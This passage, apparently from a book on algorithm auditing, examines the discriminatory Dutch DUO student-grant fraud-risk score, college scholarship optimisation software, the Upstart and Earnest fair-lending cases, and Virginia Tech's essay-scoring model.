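DUO sorted the scores into six categories: very high risk (80 and above), high (60 to 79), medium (40 to 59), low (20 to 39), very low (1 to 19) and unknown (0). Auditors later combined the top two categories as high risk. A 20-year-old living 7 km from their parents was therefore high risk if they were on any vocational or higher professional course, but medium risk if they were at university. DUO put students in the unknown category when it had no address for either parent.

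According to Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), DUO employees worked through a list for each region in order of score and chose whom to check. Besides the score, they considered, for example, how many people lived at an address relative to its floor area, and whether the student was registered with relatives. Their instructions excluded student houses and care institutions from visits. An outside firm then visited the address or questioned the neighbours. If DUO concluded from the firm's report that the student did not live there, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine.

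Much of this rested on untested assumptions. DUO rated vocational students as riskier because it assumed that, with so many vocational colleges, they had less need to leave home. Its staff also thought fraud was less likely in student houses, where students with a migration background were less likely to live, as NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* reported.

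### Journalists and lawyers

In June 2023 three Dutch news organisations, the Hoger Onderwijs Persbureau, Investico and NOS op 3, published a survey of lawyers who had defended students accused of this fraud. They approached 70 lawyers, and 32 shared information on 376 court cases. The lawyers said the student had a migration background in 367 of these (98%). DUO was losing about one case in four.

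The figure was alarming, but it was not a selection rate, which would have required data on all grant recipients. More than half of the lawyers had not supplied data, and students who go to court may differ from those who accept a fine.

DUO responded that its algorithm did not use ethnicity or nationality, as the Dutch education ministry told parliament (Ministerie van OCW, 2023). That was true, but distance and education could still act as proxies for them. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, immediately stopped the risk-based selection and commissioned the consultancy PwC to investigate.

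PwC had no data on individual students' origins, so it compared neighbourhoods. It considered it plausible that students from neighbourhoods where many residents had a migration background were checked more often than their risk profile would predict. It also found that the ministry and DUO had not evaluated the selection process carefully or acted properly on earlier warnings. In March 2024 Dijkgraaf apologised for indirect discrimination.

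The inputs were also poor predictors of misuse. DUO had checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017, and Algorithm Audit, a non-profit foundation that tests algorithms, used the results to evaluate the criteria. The Ministerie van OCW (2024) reported that age and education did not predict misuse well enough to justify their use. Distance had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. The samples were small, so a real relationship could have gone undetected. But European law required DUO to show that its criteria were an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, and it had no validated research showing this. Computable reported that the Dutch data protection authority also found no objective justification for the criteria.

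### Counting groups without identifying students

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the collection of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, which makes it hard for an agency to compare its algorithm's results across these groups itself. The EU AI Act may allow an exception for detecting bias, but how that exception fits with the GDPR is unsettled.

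The auditors got around this in 2024 with help from the national statistics office. Statistics Netherlands linked its data on students' and parents' countries of birth to DUO's records of who received the grant and what happened at each step of the checks. It released only totals, rounded to the nearest ten, and withheld results for groups of fewer than ten people. Algorithm Audit requested totals for 1,401 groups, such as vocational students living within a kilometre of their parents, and could calculate rates by origin without learning any individual's origin.

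The 2014 figures are the most useful, because students in all types of education could still get the grant:

| Stage in 2014 | Students | Share with a non-European background |
|---|---|---|
| Received the grant | 248,650 | 22.0% |
| Rated high risk | 42,800 | 36.0% |
| Selected and visited | 2,810 | 63.2% |
| Visit found no misuse | 1,570 | 45.5% |
| Visit found misuse | 1,240 | 86.3% |

Students with a non-European background were 2.0 times as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high risk, 6.2 times as likely to be selected for a visit, and 3.0 times as likely to have a visit that found nothing wrong. The first two ratios are calculated across all grant recipients, so the 6.2 includes the effect of the score. The employees' selection roughly tripled the disparity that the score had created, so an audit of the algorithm alone would have missed most of the problem. Even among students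 already rated high risk, those with a non-European background were 5.5 times as likely to be selected.

Algorithm Audit found no indication that individual officials were prejudiced. This is only weak evidence that they were not, because the cause of the disparity in manual selection was outside the scope of its study. The work instructions may explain part of the disparity, since excluding student houses would shift visits towards students living elsewhere.

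As with admission and rejection rates, the result of the four-fifths test depends on which outcome is compared. In 2014 DUO selected about 3.2% of recipients with a non-European background for inspection and 0.5% of those of Dutch origin, a sixfold difference. Comparing the shares not selected, 96.8% and 99.5%, gives an impact ratio of 0.97, which easily passes the four-fifths rule.

DUO visited enough students to detect the disparity from a single month's visits, but it lacked the link to data on their origin. In 2014 it visited an average of 234 students a month. If it had chosen them regardless of origin, about 51 would have had a non-European background, but at the year's average rate about 148 did. That gap is roughly 15 standard errors.

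### Proxies that pulled in different directions

The totals also showed how each input worked as a proxy. In 2014, 63.3% of students in the two lowest levels of vocational education had a non-European background, against 13.2% at universities. The share was 42.1% among students living up to a kilometre from their parents (but not at the same postcode), and 11.1% among those more than 50 km away. In both cases DUO gave more points to the group with the higher share.

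Scoring by age reduced the disparity but did not cancel the effects of education and distance. The score gave older students fewer points, and recipients aged 25 or over had a non-European background unusually often, at 43.2%. Removing age from the score because it predicted misuse poorly could therefore have increased the disparity.

An audit of the risk score alone would miss the disparity in who was selected for checks in 2019. By then most recipients were vocational students, because students entering higher education from 2015 no longer qualified. Students with a non-European background were slightly less likely than students of Dutch origin to be rated high risk, at 0.9 times the rate, but were 3.6 times as likely to be selected for a check.

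The score's ratio was low because it combined two groups in different positions, which together looked almost unaffected by the score. DUO often did not know the parents' address for students who had themselves migrated from outside Europe, so many of these students were in the unknown category. Students born in the Netherlands to non-European migrants were overrepresented in the high-risk categories, as they had been in 2014.

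### The re-audit by clustering

Few organisations can ask a national statistics office to link their records. Holstege and colleagues therefore tested whether an auditor could have found the affected students without any data on origin. Their method looks for groups of similar students with unusually high or low rates of a chosen outcome, here a high-risk rating. It worked as follows on the 2014 data:

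1. They removed the 34,050 students in the unknown category, leaving 214,599. For each student they kept the type of education, age band, distance band and whether the score was high risk.
2. They set aside 20% of the students for testing and used the other 80% to find clusters.
3. The program started with all the students in one cluster. It repeatedly took the cluster where the outcome varied most and tried to split it in two, accepting the split only if both parts were large enough.
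4. They assigned each student in the test set to the cluster with the most similar profile. For each cluster, they then compared the share rated high risk with the share among all other students.
5. They applied a stricter threshold for statistical significance because they were making several comparisons.

In the third step, variation means the standard deviation. If a share *p* of a cluster is high risk, this is √[*p*(1 − *p*)], which is greatest when *p* is one half. The program therefore concentrates on splitting the most mixed clusters. It uses a method called k-modes, which describes each cluster by its most common education type, age band and distance band, and assigns each student to the cluster that matches the student on the most of these three characteristics.

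Testing the groups on held-out data helps avoid mistaking chance differences for real ones. A program that searches for groups with different rates will usually find some by chance, and those differences would look meaningful if tested on the same students. They are unlikely to reappear among students the program has not used.

The fifth step corrects for running several tests, which also raises the risk of false alarms. With a 5% threshold, three independent tests have about a 14% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the three results must be significant at about 1.7%. In Holstege and colleagues' simulations with no real bias, holding out data and correcting for multiple tests together prevented false findings.

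The program found three clusters in the 2014 data. To compare these clusters with the known disparity, the researchers used the totals from Statistics Netherlands. Each of the 160 combinations of education, age and known distance falls wholly within one cluster, so the researchers could estimate each cluster's share of students with a non-European background by taking a weighted average over its combinations.

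| Cluster | Students | Typical members | Rated high risk | Estimated non-European background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,354 | University students living far from their parents | 3% | 10% |
| 2 | 123,203 | Mostly higher professional students | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 35,042 | More vocational students, living closer to their parents | 50% | 41% |

In the test data, 49.5% of the third cluster were rated high risk, against 14.0% of everyone else. All three clusters passed the corrected test. Repeating the analysis on the 2019 data produced two clusters. In the first, 17% were rated high risk and an estimated 14% had a non-European background. In the second, 46% were rated high risk and an estimated 36% had a non-European background.

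### What clustering cannot establish

The significant test results are unsurprising, because DUO's score was a fixed rule applied to almost the same inputs that the program used for clustering. Vocational students living near their parents had higher scores because the rule gave them more points, which anyone could have seen from the points table without a statistical test. Clustering would be more useful for a tool with hundreds of inputs, or one whose workings the vendor keeps secret.

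The method also could not identify the third cluster as a disadvantaged ethnic group. Identifying it required the figures from Statistics Netherlands, or at least an expert who knew which students tend to study at vocational colleges and live near their parents. Holstege and colleagues say their tool cannot establish unlawful discrimination, and offer it as a starting point for human assessment.

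The clusters also depend on the settings. In an earlier run on the same 2014 population, with a minimum cluster size of 25,000, Algorithm Audit found clusters with 3%, 21% and 53% rated high risk. The worst cluster consisted entirely of students at vocational levels 3 and 4. An auditor who looked only at that cluster would have missed the students at levels 1 and 2, who had the highest education factor and the largest share of non-European backgrounds.

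Removing the unknown category also left out about 13,000 students with a non-European background. More importantly, the re-audit examined the rating and not the employees' selection, where most of the disparity arose. An auditor could use selection for a visit as the outcome instead. But if staff treated two students with the same education, age and distance differently because of their origin, both would be in the same cluster, and the cluster's average would not show the difference.

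### Why the visits gave biased evidence about fraud

The number of misuse cases found in a group depends on how many of its students the agency visits. The results of the visits therefore do not by themselves justify the score, even though 86.3% of the students found to have misused the grant in 2014 had a non-European background. Suppose two groups have 10,000 students each, and 5% of each group misuse the grant. If the agency makes 600 visits to the first group and 100 to the second, it will find about 30 cases in the first and 5 in the second. The first group then accounts for 86% of known misuse, although the rate of misuse is the same in both. A new risk model built from these cases would again direct more visits to the first group.

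Algorithm Audit calls this a magnifying-glass effect and says that excessive checking largely explains the high number of cases. But the number of visits is only part of the explanation, because the visits also led to findings of misuse at different rates. Algorithm Audit's figures imply a rate of about 60% for students with a non-European background and about 17% for everyone else. These rates should have been similar if the two groups had misused the grant equally often and DUO had selected and judged them in the same way.

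The difference has several possible explanations. Employees may have picked the most suspicious-looking cases in one group and a more ordinary mix in the other. Inspectors may have judged similar evidence more harshly for one group, a possibility Algorithm Audit could not examine. Or misuse may really have been more common in one group. The visit records cannot distinguish between these explanations, and the random samples from 2014 and 2017 were too small to do so.

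In 2023 the minister confirmed, in an answer published by the Tweede Kamer (lower house), that most of DUO's decisions survived objection and appeal. Algorithm Audit found that objections succeeded equally often whatever the student's origin. This is some evidence that inspectors did not judge students of some origins more harshly, unless the people reviewing objections shared the inspectors' assumptions. Neither fact is evidence about misuse among students whom DUO never visited.

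In 2014, DUO selected about 5.6% of high-risk students but only 0.4% of those with lower known scores. It therefore learned little about the students it had scored as lower risk, much as an admissions office learns little about the applicants it rejects. Statisticians can correct for unequal chances of selection by giving more weight to people who were unlikely to be picked, but only if they know those chances. DUO's employees selected students by judgement, so no record of those chances exists.

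### Random checks as a baseline

Since June 2023 DUO has chosen students for checks at random, exempting some vulnerable groups. Every other recipient has the same chance of being checked, so neither a proxy nor an employee's hunch can steer inspectors towards one group. Inspectors can still treat students unfairly during the visit, and so can DUO when it assesses the report, so both steps need to be audited too.

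Random checks also produce much more useful data. If the checks are accurate, the share of misuse in a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the share among all eligible recipients. The sample includes students who would not have been checked under the old score, so researchers can test whether a factor such as distance predicts misuse, and whether it does so equally well for different groups.

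The main drawback of random checks is that they find few cases. Suppose 5% of students misuse the grant and the population is the same as in 2014. With 400 random visits, about 88 would be to students with a non-European background. Their misuse rate would have to differ from that of students of Dutch origin by about five percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. With 4,000 visits, the number the government planned to make each year before the scandal, a difference of 1.6 points would be enough.

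If a valid risk model exists, random checks also mean visiting more honest students for each case of fraud found. This is a real drawback because home visits are intrusive. An agency could use a model for most of its checks and keep the rest random. It could then compare the two groups to see whether the model finds more misuse per visit than random selection, and it would keep collecting data on students with low scores. Without the random checks, the agency would eventually again be judging its model by cases the model had selected.

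### Repayment and damages

The biased selection also undermined decisions against individual students. On 29 October 2024, a court in Overijssel ruled that DUO had obtained its evidence against one student unlawfully, because the selection process was indirectly discriminatory. DUO had no other evidence, so the court annulled the decision. Two weeks later, the government announced that it would reverse every fine and repayment demand from 2012 to June 2023 that resulted from the risk-based checks. This affected about 10,000 students, and the government set aside €61 million for it, including €14 million for administration.

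DUO began making the repayments in September 2025. In April 2026 the Ministerie van OCW (2026) accepted that the state was also liable for damages, and proposed these standard offers:

| Group | Approximate number | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| Visited, no financial penalty | 12,000 | €500 |
| Visited, with a fine or repayment demand | 10,000 | €2,000 plus interest |
| Visited during pilots from 2009 to 2012 | Up to 4,000 | One of the above, if they come forward |

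Students who received a fine or repayment demand can refuse the standard offer and have their own losses assessed, but may end up with less. The ministry expected the scheme to cost €80 million, about half of it for administration. It aimed to start the scheme after the summer of 2026 and finish in 2030.

The plan compensates some students who claimed the grant dishonestly. In *Motie van het lid Boomsma*, a motion proposed in parliament, Boomsma (2026) called it unjust to reward people for fraud and asked the government to make its offers only to those wrongly accused. But separating the two groups would mean relying on the same visit reports that the government regards as unlawful evidence, and the ministry had already said it could not establish years later who had been entitled to the grant. An audit in 2012 could have kept the ministry from having to choose between paying dishonest students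 and leaving honest ones with a penalty.

### The search for a new process

DUO is now developing a process that begins with the least intrusive measures. It has added information about checks to the online application form. In a pilot, it asked randomly chosen students for written proof that they lived away from home, such as a rental contract, and a large share of them sent it. Ministerie van OCW's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026), a progress report from June, says these document checks will become permanent. Home visits would come later, if the documents leave too much doubt. The ministry has yet to decide on the other steps, and aims to introduce the process during the 2026/27 academic year after an external review. Students with informal housing may find it harder to produce a contract, so it would be worth measuring response rates by group from the start.

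Whether DUO should return to risk scoring is disputed. Amnesty International's *Roekeloze risicoprofilering* (2024) called for strict regulation of such systems. In June 2026 a state commission against discrimination and racism went further and advised the government to stop data-driven profiling in its services, according to Advalvas' *‘Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude’* (2026). The ministry argued in 2024 that some risk-based selection seemed necessary for effective checks. It promised to test proposed inputs for correlation with migration background and to check any new algorithm periodically once it was in use. This periodic check is called an *algoritme-apk* in Dutch, after the country's regular vehicle inspection.

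The ministry is building a secure environment to analyse past checks and design a new model, but it said in its June 2026 report that it still lacked enough clean, reliable data on checks and their outcomes to validate one scientifically. Three years of random checks had not fixed this, possibly because they produce so few positive cases. If 5% of students misuse the grant, 1,000 random visits will find about 50 cases, spread over as many as 160 combinations of education, age and distance. Records from before June 2023 contain many more cases, but using them to validate a new model would mean testing it on students chosen by the old selection process.

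## Scholarship offers and student loans set by predictive models

The Dutch auditors had DUO's formula and records of what happened to each student. Outsiders know much less about the software that American colleges use to set scholarship offers, because vendors and colleges keep most of the details private. Student lending is a useful comparison, since a law firm spent more than three years testing one lender's model, and another lender has agreed with a state attorney general to test its models every year.

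### How the software chooses an award

A college uses its enrolment model to predict each admitted student's chance of enrolling at different award levels, then picks the set of awards with the best total result. Vendors most often cite logistic regression, the method behind GRADE, according to Brookings. The predictions are poor for any one student, who may hold several offers, but they add up to a useful estimate for the whole class. If the target is tuition revenue, the calculation for each applicant is

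expected revenue = chance of enrolling × (tuition − award)

Suppose tuition is $30,000 and the college can award either $5,000 or $10,000. Groups A and B have the same financial need, but students in group A have fewer other options, so a larger award has less effect on whether they enroll.

| | Chance of enrolling with $5,000 | Expected revenue | Chance of enrolling with $10,000 | Expected revenue |
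|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 30% | $7,500 | 33% | $6,600 |
| Group B | 20% | $5,000 | 35% | $7,000 |

The college earns the most by giving $5,000 to group A and $10,000 to group B, so students with equal need receive unequal aid. The larger award cuts what each student pays from $25,000 to $20,000, so the college recovers the difference only if students become at least 25% more likely to enroll. The larger award makes students in group A 10% more likely to enroll and students in group B 75% more likely.

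With 1,000 applicants in each group, the unequal awards enroll 650 students and bring in $14.5 million. Offering everyone $10,000 would enroll 680 students and bring in $13.6 million, about 6% less. If group A consisted mostly of people from a protected group, the equal offer would be a less discriminatory alternative, and the college would have to argue that it needed the extra revenue.

A proxy for race or sex may also predict a weak response to scholarship money. Brookings suggests that students who apply to only a few colleges may respond less, but rich students may too, so the disparity could run in either direction. Early-decision applicants are an extreme case of weak response because they commit to attend if admitted. A proposed class action accuses 32 elite universities of using early decision to raise tuition, and Law360's *Mass. Judge Lets Early-Decision Antitrust Suit Proceed*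 reported in August 2026 that a federal judge had refused to dismiss the case against them.

Staff and consultants have mostly compared award plans by hand, for example by dividing students into thirds by grades and test scores. An optimisation program can try thousands of plans within limits the college sets, such as a total budget. Researchers at the University of Washington used one at a large public university and raised the share of admitted out-of-state students who enrolled from 12.1% to 14.8%. Under the chosen plan, the university spent less on aid and added a smaller scholarship worth 4 to 8% of tuition. The default setting in one vendor's software, Othot, minimised aid while maintaining enrolment.

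A college can also use the limits to protect students. It could reject any plan that gives one group much less aid than another with the same need, or that the model predicts will leave a group underrepresented. Using race directly in such a limit would raise the separate question of disparate treatment.

### What an auditor would compare

Admission rates would reveal nothing about the unequal awards, because the college has already admitted everyone in the example. Enrolment rates would not reveal much either. They are 30% for group A and 35% for group B, an impact ratio of 0.86, which passes the four-fifths rule. The auditor needs to compare the awards themselves. Since an award is an amount and not a yes-or-no decision, a suitable measure is the standardised mean difference:

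standardised mean difference = difference between two groups' averages ÷ standard deviation across everyone

Real protected groups would not match groups A and B exactly. Suppose 60% of a protected group respond to money like group A, compared with 40% of an equally large comparison group. The average award would be $7,000 in the protected group and $8,000 in the comparison group. The standard deviation is $2,500, so the standardised difference is 0.4. For loan prices, the auditors of the lender Upstart treated a standardised difference above 0.3 as large enough to investigate.

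The auditor should next compare students with the same need, since a difference in average aid may simply reflect a difference in family income. The auditor should be wary of adjusting for anything else. Home address and interest shown in the college, for instance, may be the proxies that caused the disparity, and adjusting for them could hide it. It would also help to see how each group was predicted to respond to money and which plans the college rejected.

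Outcomes after enrolment also matter. Brookings cites a study in which an extra $1,000 of unsubsidised loans reduced low-income students' likelihood of graduating by more than 5%. A student in group A might still enrol with the smaller award, borrow the difference and be less likely to finish, but an enrolment model would count that student as a success.

A college could make the basic comparison itself, because it has its award records and often demographic data. An outsider would need the college's cooperation. Brookings found that vendors and colleges disclosed little about their data, the type of model and its settings, how they evaluated the model, what they told staff, or what happened to the students. Paired tests are also difficult, because a tester would have to submit false applications and financial-aid forms.

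The data also become less informative as the college uses the software. If the college always offers group A $5,000, it stops learning how group A would respond to $10,000. In the example, the larger award would be the better choice for group A if 38% accepted it instead of 33%, but the college would have no recent evidence to correct its estimate. DUO had a similar problem with the students it rarely visited. Brookings suggests leaving some randomly chosen awards to human judgement and comparing them with the software's. Varying some awards at random would give more direct evidence of how students respond.

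### The congressional letters

In October 2025, the Republican chairmen of the House and Senate Judiciary Committees wrote to five organisations about software that helps set college prices. Two were the consulting firms EAB and Ruffalo Noel Levitz. Most colleges hire one of these firms or a smaller competitor. The others were Oracle, Ellucian and the College Board, which licenses a tool for calculating need-based aid. The lawmakers asked for a description of each product, the purpose of any pricing algorithm, the data used to train it and the names of client institutions, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Republicans Demand Information From Firms That Help Set College Prices* (2025).

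The lawmakers were concerned about price-fixing. They wrote that colleges that knowingly use a common pricing formula, even through an outside company, are probably breaking antitrust law. MLex's *US lawmakers query College Board over enrollment management software* (2025) reported a further worry that colleges were using such software to maximise profits. The reported demands did not include awards broken down by race or sex. Full answers would still help an auditor, who needs to know which colleges use which model and what data go into it to request the right records.

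The scale of the data explains some of the suspicion. EAB advertised using up to 200 variables to set one student's price, drawn from more than 350 clients and 1.5 billion "student interactions". Antitrust lawyers wanted to know whether competing colleges were in effect setting prices from pooled data, and whether the firms updated their models during the application season. Another vendor, Liaison, now advertises "continuous" optimisation of aid in *Financial Aid Optimization*. If a college adjusts its awards during the season, an audit of its autumn offers may not describe its spring offers.

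On the day of the letters, EAB, Ellucian and the College Board said they were reviewing them, Oracle declined to comment, and Ruffalo Noel Levitz did not immediately respond. EAB had earlier told Brookings that it examined how award plans affected diversity and access as well as revenue. Georgia Nugent, a former president of two colleges that had used both consulting firms, said the colleges "didn't just blindly take what the algorithm said" and rejected suggestions that conflicted with their values. Her account is a reasonable answer to the charge that colleges had handed over their decisions, but it is weaker evidence about discrimination, because someone reviewing individual offers might not notice a difference in group averages.

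### How the Upstart monitorship began

Upstart, an online lending platform, uses a model that considers applicants' education and credit records to approve and price loans made by its partner banks. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published a paired test of Upstart's online quotation tool. The Center requested quotes to refinance $30,000 of student loans for a 24-year-old New Yorker, changing only the college. Over the life of the loan, a graduate of New York University would pay $3,499 less than a graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, and $1,724 less than a graduate of New Mexico State, which serves many Hispanic students.

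Upstart replied that the group had made 26 requests over two and a half months, using one person's credit report. It said that changes to both the report and the model in that time accounted for about half of the difference, so roughly half remained even by its own account. It added that the Howard graduate had received a better rate than about half of the 26 applicants. The group disputed that the credit score had changed in any relevant way during that time. Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, later took no position on the test. The dispute shows why testers should submit paired applications at almost the same time, especially to a model that changes often.

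Upstart's answers to a group of Democratic senators showed that it had sorted about 2,700 colleges into eight tiers, mainly by the average admission-test scores of their incoming students, and that more than 95% of historically Black institutions fell in the bottom half. The senators' review, published by Senator Warren's office, also found that the lenders and service providers they questioned often had inadequate programmes for complying with anti-discrimination law.

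Upstart then stopped using admission-test scores and grouped colleges by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted for colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one minority group. If graduates of such a college earned 10% more than the average for these colleges, the model treated them as earning 10% more than the average for all the others. Upstart made these changes before any independent testing, and the auditors did not measure the effect of the changes.

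In December 2020 Upstart, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed Relman Colfax as a neutral monitor. Under the agreement (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020), the firm would look for adverse effects on protected groups and for less discriminatory alternatives that "maintain the Model's predictiveness". The parties later disagreed over what maintaining predictiveness meant.

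### What the monitor measured

Lenders outside the mortgage market usually do not know an applicant's race. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021) therefore used estimates of race based on surname and place of residence. An applicant with an estimated 50% chance of being Black and 50% of being white counted as half a person in each group. The estimates were too unreliable to test results for Native American or multiracial applicants.

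The auditors calculated impact ratios for loan approvals and investigated any that were statistically significant and below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule. They argued that a strict threshold suited an automated model because a lender can change the model's inputs and predict the effect fairly precisely, which is harder with a hiring procedure. They did not adjust for creditworthiness at this stage, because that would assume the existing credit criteria could not be replaced with less discriminatory ones.

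In the first quarter of 2021, the approval-rate ratio for Black applicants was below the 0.90 threshold. Women also had a lower approval rate than men, but their ratio was above the threshold. Hispanic applicants, Asian applicants and those aged 62 or over had favourable ratios. Interest rates differed somewhat, but no difference exceeded the 0.3 threshold.

The next report, Relman Colfax (2022), found the same problem for Black applicants in the third quarter of 2021, and Upstart's own figures showed it again in early 2022. By then Upstart also reported an adverse ratio for Hispanic applicants, though it remained above 0.90. The change could have come from the applicants, the model or how Upstart did the calculation. A one-off audit in early 2021 would not have detected this change.

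The auditors also looked for close proxies, inputs that help the model only or mainly because they reveal a protected characteristic. They found no good evidence of proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. But they tested inputs one at a time, so they could not rule out that the model combined several harmless-looking ones into a proxy. They did not conclude that Upstart had broken the law. In National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, the company called the disparity "an industry-wide challenge" rooted in decades of racial inequity, and said its model was among the fairest in the market.

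### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The low ratio for Black applicants led the auditors to search for an alternative. They proceeded as follows:

1. They tried many combinations of the model's existing inputs, looking for ones that reduced the disparity while keeping the predictions reasonably accurate.
2. They adjusted the settings that control how the model learns from the data.
3. They trained each new version and calculated its prediction error and its impact ratios.
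4. They ruled out versions that were meaningfully less accurate, failed ordinary validation checks, or created a significant new disparity for another group.

The 0.90 threshold also matters in the last step. In the auditors' hypothetical example, a new model raises the ratio for Black applicants from 0.68 to 0.88 but lowers the ratio for women from 0.99 to 0.98. A rule against making any group worse off would exclude this model, but the threshold allows it because the ratio for women is still well above 0.90.

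Two candidates stood out:

| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Impact ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | 0.90 or above for every group tested |
| Applicants accepting loans | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |

Upstart would have earned more in fees from either model, but its lending partners would have borne the expected loss of profit. The loss is uncertain, because the calculation assumes the existing model's predictions are exactly right, and the auditors had found that the model overestimated defaults, at least on loans from 2017 and early 2018. Model 2 was as good as the existing model at identifying borrowers who would default. Its extra error apparently came from predicting early repayment, which also affects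 lenders' profits but does not put the borrower in difficulty.

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart replaced the model under test before the firm finished its analysis. The firm instead advised Upstart to repeat the search on future versions.

### How much accuracy a lender must give up

The disagreement was about when two models are accurate enough to count as equivalent. Both sides used cross-validation, which divides past loans into several parts, trains the model on all but one of them and measures its error on the part left out, then repeats this for every part. They drew different conclusions from the results, as an invented example with five parts shows:

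| Part left out | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 480 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 520 | 500 |
| Alternative | 484 | 495 | 506 | 515 | 525 | 505 |

Relman Colfax looked at how much the existing model's error varied. Here the standard error of its average is about 7, so its average on similar data would probably fall between 493 and 507. The alternative's average of 505 is inside that range, so the firm would treat the two models as comparable. Upstart compared the two models part by part. The alternative is worse on every part, by 4 to 6 points, and the average difference of 5 has a standard error of only 0.3, so by this test the alternative is clearly less accurate.

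Upstart's method is better for finding out whether one model is less accurate than another, because it tests both models on the same loans, so any unusually difficult loans affect them equally. But a real difference can still be too small to matter. Relman Colfax argued that Upstart had accepted the uncertainty in its own model's performance when it started using the model, and could hardly object to an alternative that performed within the same range.

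A weakness of this argument is that the range depends partly on how much testing the lender does. For Upstart's model, the range was 10 points either side with five parts, but closer to 5 with the 15 comparisons that Upstart used. Model 2's extra error of 4.8 points only just fits within the narrower range, which the auditors thought was probably too narrow because the 15 results were not independent. Even so, the accuracy a lender must give up should depend on the consequences for its business, which more testing does not change. Some lenders set a limit in advance, such as a 5% fall in their accuracy measure, and use the same limit to decide when an ageing model needs rebuilding.

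Relman Colfax had some evidence that small differences in error between models shrink once the models are in use. It trained a simplified version of the model and a less discriminatory alternative on loans from before December 2018. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than the simplified model's on loans from the same period but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019, and it did better on two of five parts of the later data. The test was imperfect because the auditors had used later loans when choosing which inputs to remove, and because no lender knows how the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

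Upstart answered that its business depended on giving lenders and investors the most accurate predictions possible. A joint statement on Upstart's website records its view that the monitor's proposal would unacceptably compromise accuracy. The company offered its own alternative, but the monitor did not validate its benefits. The final report, Relman Colfax (2024), recorded an impasse. It warned that a lender that accepts only alternatives exactly matching its existing model's accuracy will rarely adopt any, and that its testing risks becoming "window-dressing". A model built to minimise one measure of error will usually beat its alternatives on that measure. Similarly, a college that built its award plan to maximise revenue could reject equal awards because they would reduce revenue, even slightly.

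Upstart still adopted nearly all the monitorship's other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, and improved the tests it runs before every model update. Citing the cost, it planned to use its newest method of reducing disparities only when a ratio fell below 0.80. Relman Colfax recommended that lenders regularly test models while they are in use and also examine their own marketing.

### The Earnest settlement

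Upstart had agreed to outside testing, but Earnest, a private student lender, faced a state investigation. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025). The office's *Assurance of Discontinuance* sets out the terms and includes Earnest's denial of the allegations and of any violation of the law.

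The attorney general alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. Until September 2017, its refinancing model used the cohort default rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. According to the attorney general, using this rate penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Earnest was also judging applicants by how other people from their college had repaid. A 2014 federal order had already barred another student lender, Sallie Mae, from using the rate.

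Until 2018, Earnest also allegedly let staff override the model's recommendations without a written policy on when to do so, and it allegedly designed a later model at least partly to reproduce earlier decisions. Until June 2023, it allegedly rejected all applicants who were neither citizens nor green-card holders automatically. When staff had to explain a rejection, they allegedly chose from a menu that sometimes lacked the real reason, so they picked another.

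Under the settlement, Earnest may no longer use the cohort default rate or a college's rank in its models, or reject people automatically for lacking a green card. It must also:

- test its models and automatic rejection rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee
- review any decisions left to human judgement every year
- keep an inventory of each model's training data, settings, dates of use and test results
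- keep a record of each lending decision for four years
- report to the attorney general after an initial review, and then annually for three years

The inventory and decision records would let an investigator determine which model rejected an applicant and whether Earnest had tested it. The requirement to retest after an update addresses a problem in the Upstart case, where the model changed before the auditors had finished. But the settlement sets no impact ratio at which Earnest must act, and does not specify how much accuracy Earnest should give up for a less discriminatory model. Earnest does not have to publish its test results, so borrowers and outside researchers may never see them.

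## Virginia Tech's essay reader

For applicants entering in 2026, Virginia Tech, a public university, used a language model built by its own researchers in place of one of the two people who scored each admissions essay. The university has made only a general promise to monitor the system, whereas Earnest has to report its test results to a state attorney general. Virginia Tech appears to have published no comparison of the model's scores by group, either from its development or from its first year in use.

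### How an essay gets its score

Virginia Tech received 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, each with four short essays. Two people scored every essay on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. Under a system Virginia Tech announced in July 2025, one person and a model score each essay, and a second person reads it if their scores differ by more than two points.

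The model's main benefit is speed. It can process about 250,000 essays in under an hour, Gecker reported, while a person averages two minutes on each. Juan Espinoza, the vice provost for enrollment management, estimated that the university would save at least 8,000 hours. At that rate, dropping one human reading of about 230,000 essays would save roughly 7,700 hours, so the estimate seems to leave out the time people spend resolving disagreements.

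The university says the model confirms a human score. WSLS's *VT to incorporate AI in its admissions process* (2025) quotes a spokesperson as saying that "people and people alone" make scoring decisions. People do make the admissions decisions, but the model's score determines whether a second person reads an essay. In its announcements, Virginia Tech did not explain whether the first reader sees the model's score before scoring the essay, or how the university combines two scores that are close together.

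Espinoza said the model had learned from past applicants' essays and the scoring rubric. Louis Hickman, a psychology researcher who works on machine learning, leads the team. According to Virginia Tech's *FAQs*, the researchers validated the model and "rigorously tested" it for accuracy and fairness. The university did not define fairness or give a sample size, rate of agreement or list of the groups compared, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the test was.

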